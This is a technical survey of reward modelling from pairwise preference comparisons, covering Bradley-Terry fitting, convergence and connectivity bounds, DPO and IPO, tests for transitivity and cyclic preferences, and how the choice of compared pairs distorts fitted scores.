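Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings in this way converges to the true preference probabilities if the true score is a smooth enough function of the embedding. The speed depends on the embedding's dimension. If the smoothness term in their bound is 4 and the embedding has 2,000 dimensions, the bound shrinks roughly like n^(-0.002), where n is the number of comparisons, so doubling the data lowers it by about 0.1%. The theorem therefore does not explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

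### What scores cost

Labels carry information about probabilities, and turning a probability back into a score gap magnifies its error. For small errors, the learner divides by the slope of the logistic curve, P(1 - P):

| Score gap | Preference probability | Slope | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | about 510 |
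| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | about 2,200 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | about 40,500 |

Converting a probability into a score gap divides any error in the probability by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, approximately. An error of 0.001 shifts the estimated gap by about 0.005 at a gap of 1, and by about 0.4 at a gap of 6, where the curve is much flatter. A learner that estimates payoffs avoids this division. Theorists often assume that gaps are too small to reach the flat part of the curve. In the Bradley-Terry version of their work, Wu and colleagues limit scores to between 0 and 1, so no gap exceeds 1 and the slope never falls below about 0.197. Sun and colleagues' bound on score gaps includes the same division, and they conclude that judges should compare answers whose scores are fairly close.

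Scores can also become infinite. If an option wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem of Ford that gives the exact condition for a finite and unique solution when the sum of the scores is fixed. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. Data that compare each answer only once always fail this condition, because every winner is undefeated. Penalizing large scores restores a finite solution, and computing scores from a limited set of features often does too.

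Even without undefeated options, the comparisons must link all the options. If judges compare English answers only with English ones and French answers only with French ones, the learner can add any constant to all the French scores without changing the loss. Linking a hundred options takes at least 99 different pairs. If a researcher picks pairs at random, it typically takes about 230 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Fang and colleagues report that, as the number of options grows, maximum likelihood can estimate all the scores accurately once the share of pairs compared is a constant multiple of the threshold for linking the options.

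### Margin and connectivity

A set of comparisons can link all the options but link some of them only weakly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures the strength of the links with a quantity called connectivity, λ. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of score functions f and h in the class. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two functions' score gaps over the comparison distribution. The denominator is the variance of f - h within each prompt, over the answers on which the model will be tested. When λ is low, two score functions can agree closely on the compared pairs and still disagree on the test answers.

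Suppose four options form two groups of two, and the test uses all four equally. If f exceeds h by 1 on one group and equals it on the other, the variance of f - h is 0.25. If only 1% of the comparisons are between the groups, the average squared difference in gaps is 0.01, so λ is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. λ is 2.67 if the learner spreads the comparisons evenly over all six pairs, and 0 if no comparisons are between the groups. For a table of scores, λ matches the Fiedler value, a standard measure in graph theory of how hard a network is to cut in two.

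When the class contains the true scores, Pukdee and colleagues bound the average squared error of the estimated gaps on test pairs by a constant times

(complexity of the class + a term of order 1/√n) / λ

The complexity term is the Rademacher complexity from the previous section. It also usually shrinks like 1/√n, so the bound shrinks at the slow rate. The factor 1/λ plays a similar role to the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use for payoffs, but it averages over the test distribution instead of taking the worst pair. In the example, moving from even comparisons to 1% crossing makes the bound 67 times larger.

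The margin of a pair is the true gap between its scores. A learner orders the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin. Suppose 95% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the average squared error in the gap is 0.01. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs have an error of 0.5 or more, so the learner orders at least 91% correctly. Pukdee and colleagues state the general version of this bound and choose the cutoff, here 0.5, that gives the best guarantee.

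When two answers' scores differ by 6, a handful of comparisons is usually enough to tell which is better, but measuring the gap itself takes tens of thousands. The advice to compare answers with close scores applies to measuring the gap, not to finding the better answer.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items whose known scores came from a small neural network. They drew winners and losers according to the Bradley-Terry model. Spacing the scores evenly while keeping their order raised accuracy, mostly when data were scarce. They also varied the losing answers from very poor to nearly the best. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, although high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing answers to maximise connectivity helped when the margins were large, but not when the margins were too small for the learner to order the pairs.

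They also trained a linear scoring function on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test set came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with new labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
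| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats the two datasets that emphasise safety, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback combines fairly high connectivity with the largest margins. However, there are only four datasets, and UltraFeedback also has the advantage of matching the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF has lower margins and connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, though the difference is within the noise. The margins are calculated from the fitted scores because the true scores are unknown.

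### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to rank answers correctly but need not predict probabilities accurately. They call this requirement order consistency. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Replacing the scores 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 10 leaves that choice unchanged.

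The defence is weaker when developers use the scores to train a policy, because the size of the gaps between scores then matters, not only their order. Developers usually start from a reference policy and penalise the new policy's KL divergence from it. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(η × score) and rescales, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. If η is 1 and the reference policy gives three answers equal probability, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the best answer a probability of 0.67. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 rank the answers the same way but give the best one a probability of 0.9998.

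Order consistency does allow weaker assumptions about judges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the paper, shows how the logistic curve can arise. Each judge adds a personal bias to the true score of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The argument for order consistency assumes only that judges are right more often when the gap between true scores is larger. It still assumes that true scores exist, so it does not cover cycles.

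One alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. The learner splits each comparison into two examples, one answer labeled "won" and one labeled "lost", and trains the classifier to predict the label from a single answer. The log-odds of winning serve as the score. For the three answers with Bradley-Terry scores of about 1.4, 0 and -1.4, the log-odds are about 1.9, 0 and -1.9 if every pair is compared equally often. The spacing changes but the order stays the same. The order can be wrong if some kinds of answer are mostly compared with weak ones, because the classifier's input leaves out the other answer.

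Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for order consistency, but it is useful only when the labels are nearly perfect. If a model agrees with at least a share 1 - δε of the labels, it orders at least a share 1 - 4ε - δ of the pairs correctly, minus a further term for pairs that judges find hard. If 5% of labels are wrong, we can't expect a model to agree with more than 95% of them. The best choice of δ and ε then guarantees only about 11% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing.

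The evidence for the classifier is therefore experimental. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model in place of a human judge. They compared the trained models by best-of-500 sampling, scoring each chosen answer with that same reward model. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%.

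The simulated labels came from a logistic function of the true score gap, so the Bradley-Terry assumption always held. The classifier's advantage must therefore come from how the methods behave with limited, noisy data. The results give no evidence about judges whose preferences no score can describe.

In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. The gain was largest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Comparisons across prompts also determine the constant for each prompt, which comparisons within a prompt leave free. A reward model can easily label such pairs, but a person may struggle to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of tax advice.

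Developers can also collect ratings and train a model to predict them. The reward-model literature calls this regression, but it is different from least squares on comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) notes a lack of evidence that either rating regression or Bradley-Terry training is better on matched data, because the two need labels in different formats and public datasets lacked matched sets of both.

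### Squared loss in direct policy training

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Write π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, and let

h(a,b) = log(π(a)/π(b)) - log(π₀(a)/π₀(b))

Here h is how much the new policy has shifted towards a over b. Under the formula, the score gap equals h/η, so DPO puts h/η into the logistic loss and adjusts the policy instead of a separate score function.

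*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a wins every recorded comparison with b, the loss keeps falling as h grows. The best policy then gives b zero probability, however strongly the objective is meant to keep the policy close to the reference. Such one-sided records are common in small samples. If a's true probability of beating b is 0.8, a wins all of three comparisons 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that using a separate reward model partly prevents this problem in practice, because developers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite.

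Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average probability of beating an answer drawn from a fixed policy μ, minus the KL penalty. Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, the optimal shift is bounded:

h(a,b) = η × (P(a beats μ) - P(b beats μ))

A learner can reach this policy by least squares. The learner enters each comparison twice, and the target for h is η when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser comes first. Swapping the answers changes the sign of h, so the average of the two squared errors is (h - η)²/2 + h²/2, which equals (h - η/2)² plus a constant. IPO therefore minimises the squared difference between h, the shift towards the winner, and η/2. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) places both methods in one family, where the logistic loss gives DPO and the squared loss gives IPO.

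When one of two answers always wins and μ and the reference policy are both uniform, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 when η is 1 and 0.51 when η is 0.1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 in both cases. Azar and colleagues, who did not test language models, found the same pattern when they trained small policies on three comparisons, A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO put all its probability on A at every setting, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong.

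A bounded shift may be too small to reverse a strong preference in the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss on a pair can still rank it wrongly. For example, if η is 1 and the reference policy makes the losing answer twice as likely as the winner, the trained policy still makes the losing answer 1.2 times as likely as the winner. A large enough η corrects the order by weakening the pull towards the reference.

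IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model to be true, but it still gives each answer a single score. In the ±1 coding, it fits the label with s(a) - s(b), where s(a) is 2/η times the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a). It therefore belongs in the squared-loss, one-score cell of the table, with a straight line in place of the logistic curve. If both answers in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the best s(a) is the average payoff of a against μ, up to a constant, so the scores depend on μ. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), later researchers showed that when the comparisons are collected online during training, minimising the IPO loss is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

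## Testing whether a single score can represent the preferences

Maximum likelihood returns scores for almost any comparisons that link the options, so a successful fit is no evidence that judges choose according to scores. The right test depends on what the scores are supposed to represent. The requirements, from weakest to strongest, are weak stochastic transitivity (some ranking agrees with every majority), strong stochastic transitivity (win rates also grow as options get further apart in that ranking) and exact Bradley-Terry form.

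Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8. The three requirements then allow different values for A against C:

| Requirement | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 16/17, about 0.94 |

If judges prefer A to C 85% of the time, the preferences contain no cycle and even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. A curve that flattens sooner than the logistic one could still turn scores into these three probabilities, whereas no curve could produce the probabilities in the earlier example of four cars.

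Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, also use a moderate condition. If A is favored over B and B over C, it requires A to beat C with at least the smaller of those two probabilities. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the moderate condition requires at least 0.7 for A over C, the strong condition requires at least 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.90. Okahara et al. point out that weak stochastic transitivity is the least demanding condition that guarantees a ranking, possibly with ties.

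Judges can agree with a ranking and still violate the strong condition if some differences are harder to notice than others. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily see that C is worse than B but tend to miss that C is worse than A. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 88% and A beats C 60%. In each pair, the majority favours the better answer, but no set of scores gives these probabilities.

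### The cycle test

The log-odds of a pair are the natural logarithm of P(x,a,b)/(1 - P(x,a,b)). In the Bradley-Terry model they equal the score gap r(x,a) - r(x,b). Adding them up around a cycle, from A to B to C and back to A, gives

(r(A) - r(B)) + (r(B) - r(C)) + (r(C) - r(A)) = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation happens in a cycle of any length.

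Xing proves the converse for any set of comparisons that links the options. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs, Bradley-Terry scores exist. We can construct them by setting one option's score to zero and giving every other option the sum of the log-odds along a path to it from the first. Two paths to the same option form a cycle, and the log-odds around that cycle sum to zero, so both paths give the same score.

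If A is preferred to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8 and A to C with probability 0.85, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1.39 + 1.39 - 1.73, or about 1.04. In the rock-paper-scissors table, every step around the cycle has probability 0.8, so the sum is 3 ln 4, or about 4.16. The test uses log-odds because payoffs can have a nonzero sum even when the preferences come from scores. The report's first table does come from scores, but its payoffs sum to 0.6 + 0.6 - 0.88 = 0.32.

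*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows that checking the triangles is enough if judges have compared every pair. If some pairs are missing, it may not be enough. For example, if judges compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there are no triangles to check, but the four log-odds can still have a nonzero sum.

The number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs minus the number of options, plus one. For a hundred answers with all 4,950 pairs compared, this gives 4,851 conditions, which equals the number of payoffs minus the 99 free scores. If only 99 pairs link the answers, there are no cycles, and scores can match any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Most reward-model datasets compare each answer only once, so they contain no cycles either. Their labels cannot be used to test the Bradley-Terry model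 without further assumptions, such as a rule for how scores depend on the text.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) uses an equivalent condition. A token sits on one option. At each step, that option is compared with a random opponent, and the token moves to the opponent if the opponent wins. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when, for every pair of options a and b, the token moves from a to b as often as from b to a in the long run. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the token spends a third of its time on each option, but it moves from B to A four times as often as from A to B.

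### Splitting the log-odds into scores and a cyclic remainder

The cycle test gives a yes or no answer for exact probabilities. The Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues adapted from geometry, measures how far the log-odds are from being differences between scores. It finds the scores whose differences are closest to the log-odds in squared distance, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

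When judges have compared every pair and all pairs have equal weight, an option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting 0 for itself. In the example with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85, A's score is (0 + 1.39 + 1.73)/3 = 1.04. B's score is 0 because its loss to A cancels its win over C. C's score is -1.04.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
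| B over C | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| C over A | -1.73 | -2.08 | 0.35 |

With three options, the cyclic part is the same at each step of the cycle and equals a third of the cycle sum. (The score gap and the cycle sum are both about 1.04 by coincidence.) The score part and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the log-odds. Here the total is 6.85, of which the scores account for 6.49 and the cyclic part for 0.36, or about 5%. In the rock-paper-scissors table, every average is zero, so the cyclic share is 100%.

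The cyclic share cannot be used to tell whether there is a majority cycle. The table above has a share of 5% and no cycle. Now suppose there are four options, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.52, and each of the three beats D with probability 0.95. No ranking agrees with all the majorities, but the cyclic share is less than 0.1%, because the large gaps between D and the other options make up nearly all of the sum of squares. A researcher can safely use scores to filter out D, but not to pick the best option.

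When some pairs are missing, the cyclic part splits again into a curl part, made up of cycles around triangles, and a harmonic part, which appears only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part is a sign that the ranking is reliable at a coarse scale but not among items ranked close together. They imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

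### When winners and losers are independent

Pukdee and colleagues connect the Bradley-Terry model to the way a dataset is produced. Suppose that for each prompt, one process draws the winning answer and another draws the losing answer, independently of the first. Let p₊(a) and p₋(a) be the probabilities of drawing a as the winner and as the loser. Given that a record contains a and b, the odds that a is the winner are

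p₊(a) p₋(b) / (p₊(b) p₋(a))

which is the ratio p₊(a)/p₋(a) divided by the same ratio for b. The preferences therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the score of a is the logarithm of p₊(a)/p₋(a). A developer who pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, and always marks the strong model's answer as preferred, gets data of this kind.

They warn that the model may be wrong for datasets in which one answer is an edited version of the other, because the winner then depends on the loser. In an extreme case, an editing system turns B into A, C into B and A into C equally often, and the developer always labels the edited version as the winner. Each answer wins as often as it loses, so if winners and losers were drawn independently, each answer would beat each of the others half the time. In the records, however, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always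 beats A.

Dependence between winners and losers does not by itself refute the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem's converse says only that if the preferences have Bradley-Terry form, some independent process would produce the same preferences, and the process that produced the data may be a different one. Suppose a language model writes both answers and judges choose between them according to Bradley-Terry scores. The probability that a is the winner and b the loser includes the factor exp(r(a))/(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), which generally is not a product of a term for a and a term for b. Winners and losers are then dependent even though the model is exactly right. Pukdee and colleagues mention standard tests of conditional independence as a possible diagnostic but expect them to be difficult for high-dimensional data such as text. Even if such a test works, a rejection does not show that no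 scores exist, though it is a reason to look more closely at how the pairs were made.

### Consistent people with cyclic majorities

A cycle in the preferences of a group does not require any member to be inconsistent. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic example in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank three options:

- Voter 1 prefers A to B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A to B.

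Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every majority is two to one, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, about 2.08. Preference data usually pool the labels of many people, so three equally large groups can produce the same cycle. Jiang and colleagues add that a single person who judges by several criteria can also have cyclic preferences, with the criteria in place of the voters.

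Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is exactly tied, a reward model can give the majority's choice in every pair the higher reward if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This condition is weak stochastic transitivity, so the 0.85 example satisfies it even though no Bradley-Terry scores fit that example.

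If a single reward represents the preferences, they cannot contain a cycle, because the reward would have to keep rising around it. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. Then some answer is unbeaten, since otherwise we could keep moving from each answer to one that beats it until we returned to an answer already visited. We give the unbeaten answer the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the remaining answers.

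Checking for triangles, or cycles of three answers, is enough to find out whether any cycle exists. Take a cycle of four or more answers in which y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃. If y₃ beats y₁, these three form a triangle. Otherwise y₁ beats y₃, and leaving out y₂ gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends in a triangle.

For three answers, which have six possible rankings, Liu and colleagues drew the shares of people holding each ranking at random and found that about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic majorities. They then consider a panel of at least three labelers in which each person's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely (social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture). Under this assumption, the probability of at least one cycle among n answers is at least 1 - c₁exp(-c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1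 exponentially fast as n grows.

If three labelers each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. A hundred answers contain 33 triples with no answers in common, and whether one forms a cycle is independent of the others. The chance that none of the 33 forms a cycle is 0.944^33, or about 15%. With 300 answers, and so 100 triples, the chance falls to 0.3%.

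Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which gives answers different weights. Each person ranks the answers by picking a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The exponential bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences accurately.

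The assumptions do not support such a broad conclusion. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person's choice between two answers follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and a reward model can match every preference probability exactly. The cycles in the theorem come from the majority votes of a small panel, whose size stays fixed while the number of answers grows. When many answers span a limited range of quality, many pairs must be nearly tied, and the panel's majority can easily favor the answer that the population likes less. With only three answers, whose weights of 16, 4 and 1 give the Bradley-Terry table from the first section, a panel of three has cyclic majorities just 0.3% of the time, and a larger panel has them even less often.

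When a learner estimates the probability that a random person prefers a to b, cycles matter if they persist as the number of people grows. Condorcet's three groups produce persistent cycles because their members disagree systematically. Cycles under impartial culture don't persist, because the population is split exactly evenly on every pair.

### Testing with a limited number of labels

Real data contain labels, not probabilities, and labels form cycles by chance. If a judge tosses a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears one time in four. With a hundred options and one toss per pair, the expected number of cyclic triples is 40,425. Even genuine preferences leave the picture unclear when there is one label per pair:

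| True preferences | Chance that three labels form a cycle |
|---|---|
| All pairs even | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry scores (0.8, 0.8 and 0.94) | 7.5% |
| Rock-paper-scissors at 0.8 | 52% |

Raw counts therefore need a null model, which describes how many cycles to expect if the hypothesis is true. The oldest, from Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, decides each comparison by a coin toss. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) points out that this model is limited because it makes every option equally likely to beat every other. Finding that fewer than one in four triples of options form cycles shows that some options are better than others, but not that scores describe the preferences.

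Jiang and colleagues quote a formula of Kendall and Babington Smith in which, with one label for every pair, the number of cyclic triples depends only on how many times each option won. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores also depend only on those totals, so two datasets with the same totals have the same scores and the same number of cyclic triples. The raw count therefore adds no information to the scores, and comparing it with a null model based on those scores does not change this.

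Repeated labels make a statistical test possible. For a single triangle, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) divides the cycle sum by its standard error. The test is for comparisons that measure the size of a difference, but the same idea works for log-odds in large samples. With 100 comparisons per pair and observed shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85, the sum is 1.04 and its standard error is 0.45. Their ratio is 2.3, enough to reject the Bradley-Terry model at the usual 5% level. With 20 comparisons per pair and the same shares, the ratio would be about 1. A researcher who tests all 161,700 triangles among a hundred options needs to allow for the roughly 8,000 that would fail at the 5% level by chance.

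Makur and Singh combine the evidence from all pairs of items into one test. For each pair, they estimate the squared difference between the true probability P that item a wins and the fitted probability F, which is P² - 2PF + F². The observed share of wins is an unbiased estimate of P, but its square overestimates P² on average because of noise. Two independent labels both favour a with probability P², so they estimate P² by the share of label pairs in which both labels favour a. This requires at least two labels for each pair of items.

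For n options with k labels on every pair, the smallest typical deviation that the test can detect is of order 1/√(nk), and no test can improve on this rate. For a hundred options and two labels per pair, that is about 0.07, ignoring constants. The standard error for a single pair can be as large as 0.35, so detecting that scores fail somewhere takes far fewer labels than identifying which pairs they fail on. The test also cannot detect deviations on pairs that nobody compared.

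In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025), Makur and Singh extend the method to curves other than the logistic one. They fit the scores on half of the labels, test them on the other half, and set the threshold by simulating data generated from scores. They apply the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, splitting the data at random many times. About 10% of the results exceeded the threshold for small groups of the most frequently compared models, and about 60% did for 21 models. The test takes the order of the answers into account, so a tendency to favour the first answer would also count against the scores.

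Xing applied the Hodge decomposition to a different selection of Arena votes, with ties removed and at least 100 votes for each pair. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 43 independent cycles. The cyclic share was 4.2%. To estimate how much of this could be noise, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from them. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. So a small part of the cyclic pattern is real, and the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly. The test does not show that any majorities form a cycle, or why the model fails to fit. The votes pool many people and prompts, and the platform chose which models to compare.

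Tests of this kind take the existence of scores or a ranking as the null hypothesis. With little data they rarely reject it, but failing to reject it is not evidence that it is true. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10 and A beats C in 6 of 10. The results agree with the ranking A, B, C. But if judges preferred C to A 55% of the time, A would still win at least 6 of the 10 comparisons 26% of the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) therefore takes the failure of weak stochastic transitivity as the null hypothesis, so that a rejection is evidence for a ranking. Okahara and colleagues instead calculate the probability, given the data and a prior, that the preferences satisfy each level of transitivity.

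Researchers rarely check the assumption that score gaps determine the comparisons, as Singh and Davidov (2026) remark in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. For language models, the main obstacle is that a single comparison per prompt gives neither repeated labels nor closed cycles. A small additional sample would provide both. Five answers to one prompt form ten pairs and six independent cycles, and labeling each pair twenty times takes 200 judgments per prompt.

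## What a Bradley-Terry fit returns when no score exists

Maximum likelihood returns scores even when the cycle test shows that none can match the preferences. With unlimited data, it returns the scores whose predictions are closest to the true preference probabilities, averaged over the comparison distribution. The distance is the KL divergence, which for a pair with true probability P and predicted probability Q is

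P × log(P/Q) + (1 - P) × log((1 - P)/(1 - Q))

Pukdee and colleagues prove this by grouping the records by pair. In a large dataset, a share P of the records for a pair have the label +1, and each adds -log(Q) to the loss. The others each add -log(1 - Q). The average loss for the pair is therefore the KL divergence between P and Q plus a term that depends only on P. The scores don't affect that term, so the learner minimises the weighted average of the divergences. Statisticians call the result a projection because it is the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the true probabilities.

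More data brings the fitted scores closer to the projection, but the distance from the projection to the truth stays the same. In the rock-paper-scissors table, each step of the cycle has probability 0.8. If each pair makes up a third of the data, every option wins half of its comparisons, so the scores are equal and every prediction is 0.5. The average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.500 for a learner who knew the true probabilities, and more data would not reduce this gap of 0.193.

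Xing shows that when preferences are close to even, this remaining error is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part of the log-odds. The approximation gives 0.24 for rock-paper-scissors, where preferences are far from even. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing tested for cycles, the best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. In rock-paper-scissors the loss is 0.278 bits, roughly 200 times the corrected figure. A model can therefore fail a statistical test and still predict nearly as well as possible on average.

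### The choice of pairs changes the scores

The projection depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose judges keep the same cyclic preferences, but 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between A and C. Scores exactly ln 2 apart, with A highest and C lowest, make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, as maximum likelihood requires. For 1,000 comparisons, they give:

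| Pair | Comparisons | Actual wins for the first answer | Predicted wins for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 450 | 360 | 300 |
| B against C | 450 | 360 | 300 |
| A against C | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The fit matches the total wins of A (380), B (450) and C (170), but its prediction in every row is wrong. It predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.2.

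As comparisons between A and C become rarer, the prediction for them gets worse:

| Share of comparisons between A and C | Score gap between neighbours | Predicted probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 17% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 3.4% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0% | 1.39 | 0.94 |

If A and B were the rarely compared pair instead, the order would be B, C, A, and if B and C were the rare pair, it would be C, A, B. Whoever chooses how often each pair is compared can therefore put any of the three options first, even if every judge's preferences stay the same.

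The misfit would be hard to detect on a test set with the same mix of pairs. With the 45/45/10 split, the fit predicts 74% of labels correctly, and even a perfect model would predict only 80%. Its excess loss is 0.123, lower than the 0.193 under equal sampling, although its prediction for A against C is much further from the truth.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that this dependence appears whenever no scores fit exactly. They study the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. After each game, the loser gives points to the winner, and a surprising result moves more points. Ratings stop changing on average when every player's predicted wins equal their actual wins, which is also the maximum-likelihood condition. They show that exactly one set of ratings meets this condition, up to an added constant, as long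 as the games link all the players.

They use the cycle test to argue that the fitted scores depend on which pairs are compared. If no scores fit the preferences exactly, some two options are linked by two chains of comparisons whose log-odds have different sums. In rock-paper-scissors, the chain through B puts A ahead of C by 2 ln 4, while the direct comparison puts C ahead by ln 4. When the data include only the comparisons along one chain, the fitted gap between the two options equals that chain's sum, so data from the other chain would give different scores.

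*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO has the same weakness, because its projection also weights each pair by its number of comparisons. Even if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the policy may be unable to represent their scores. DPO may then reverse some preferences or produce a policy with a lower average reward than the one it started from.

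### A different loss or richer features

Squared loss makes the same mistake on the 45/45/10 data. Suppose the learner predicts each payoff as a difference between two scores, without the logistic curve. Let t be the step from C to B and from B to A. The true payoffs are 0.6 for A against B, 0.6 for B against C and -0.6 for A against C, so apart from label noise the loss is

0.9 × (t - 0.6)² + 0.1 × (2t + 0.6)²

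The minimum is at t = 0.323. The predicted payoff of A against C is twice that, 0.646, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.82. If the learner passes the gaps through the logistic curve before squaring, the prediction is 0.86. Both methods rank A over C, as maximum likelihood does, because all three give each option a single score.

A class that allows a separate payoff for each pair avoids this problem with either loss. The three estimated payoffs converge to 0.6, 0.6 and -0.6 whatever the mix of comparisons, which affects only their precision. Out of 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 would be between A and C, which gives that payoff a standard error of about 0.025.

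More detailed features do not remove the error either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider scores computed from features of the answers. They split the excess loss into a part that arises because the features cannot tell some answers apart, and a part that arises because no scores fit the preferences visible through those features. In their example, A, B and C form a cycle in which each majority is two thirds. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, the cycle disappears because the merged answer is even with B, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all from the first part. If the features distinguish all three answers, the best scores are still equal and the excess loss is still 0.057, but it now comes entirely from the cycle.

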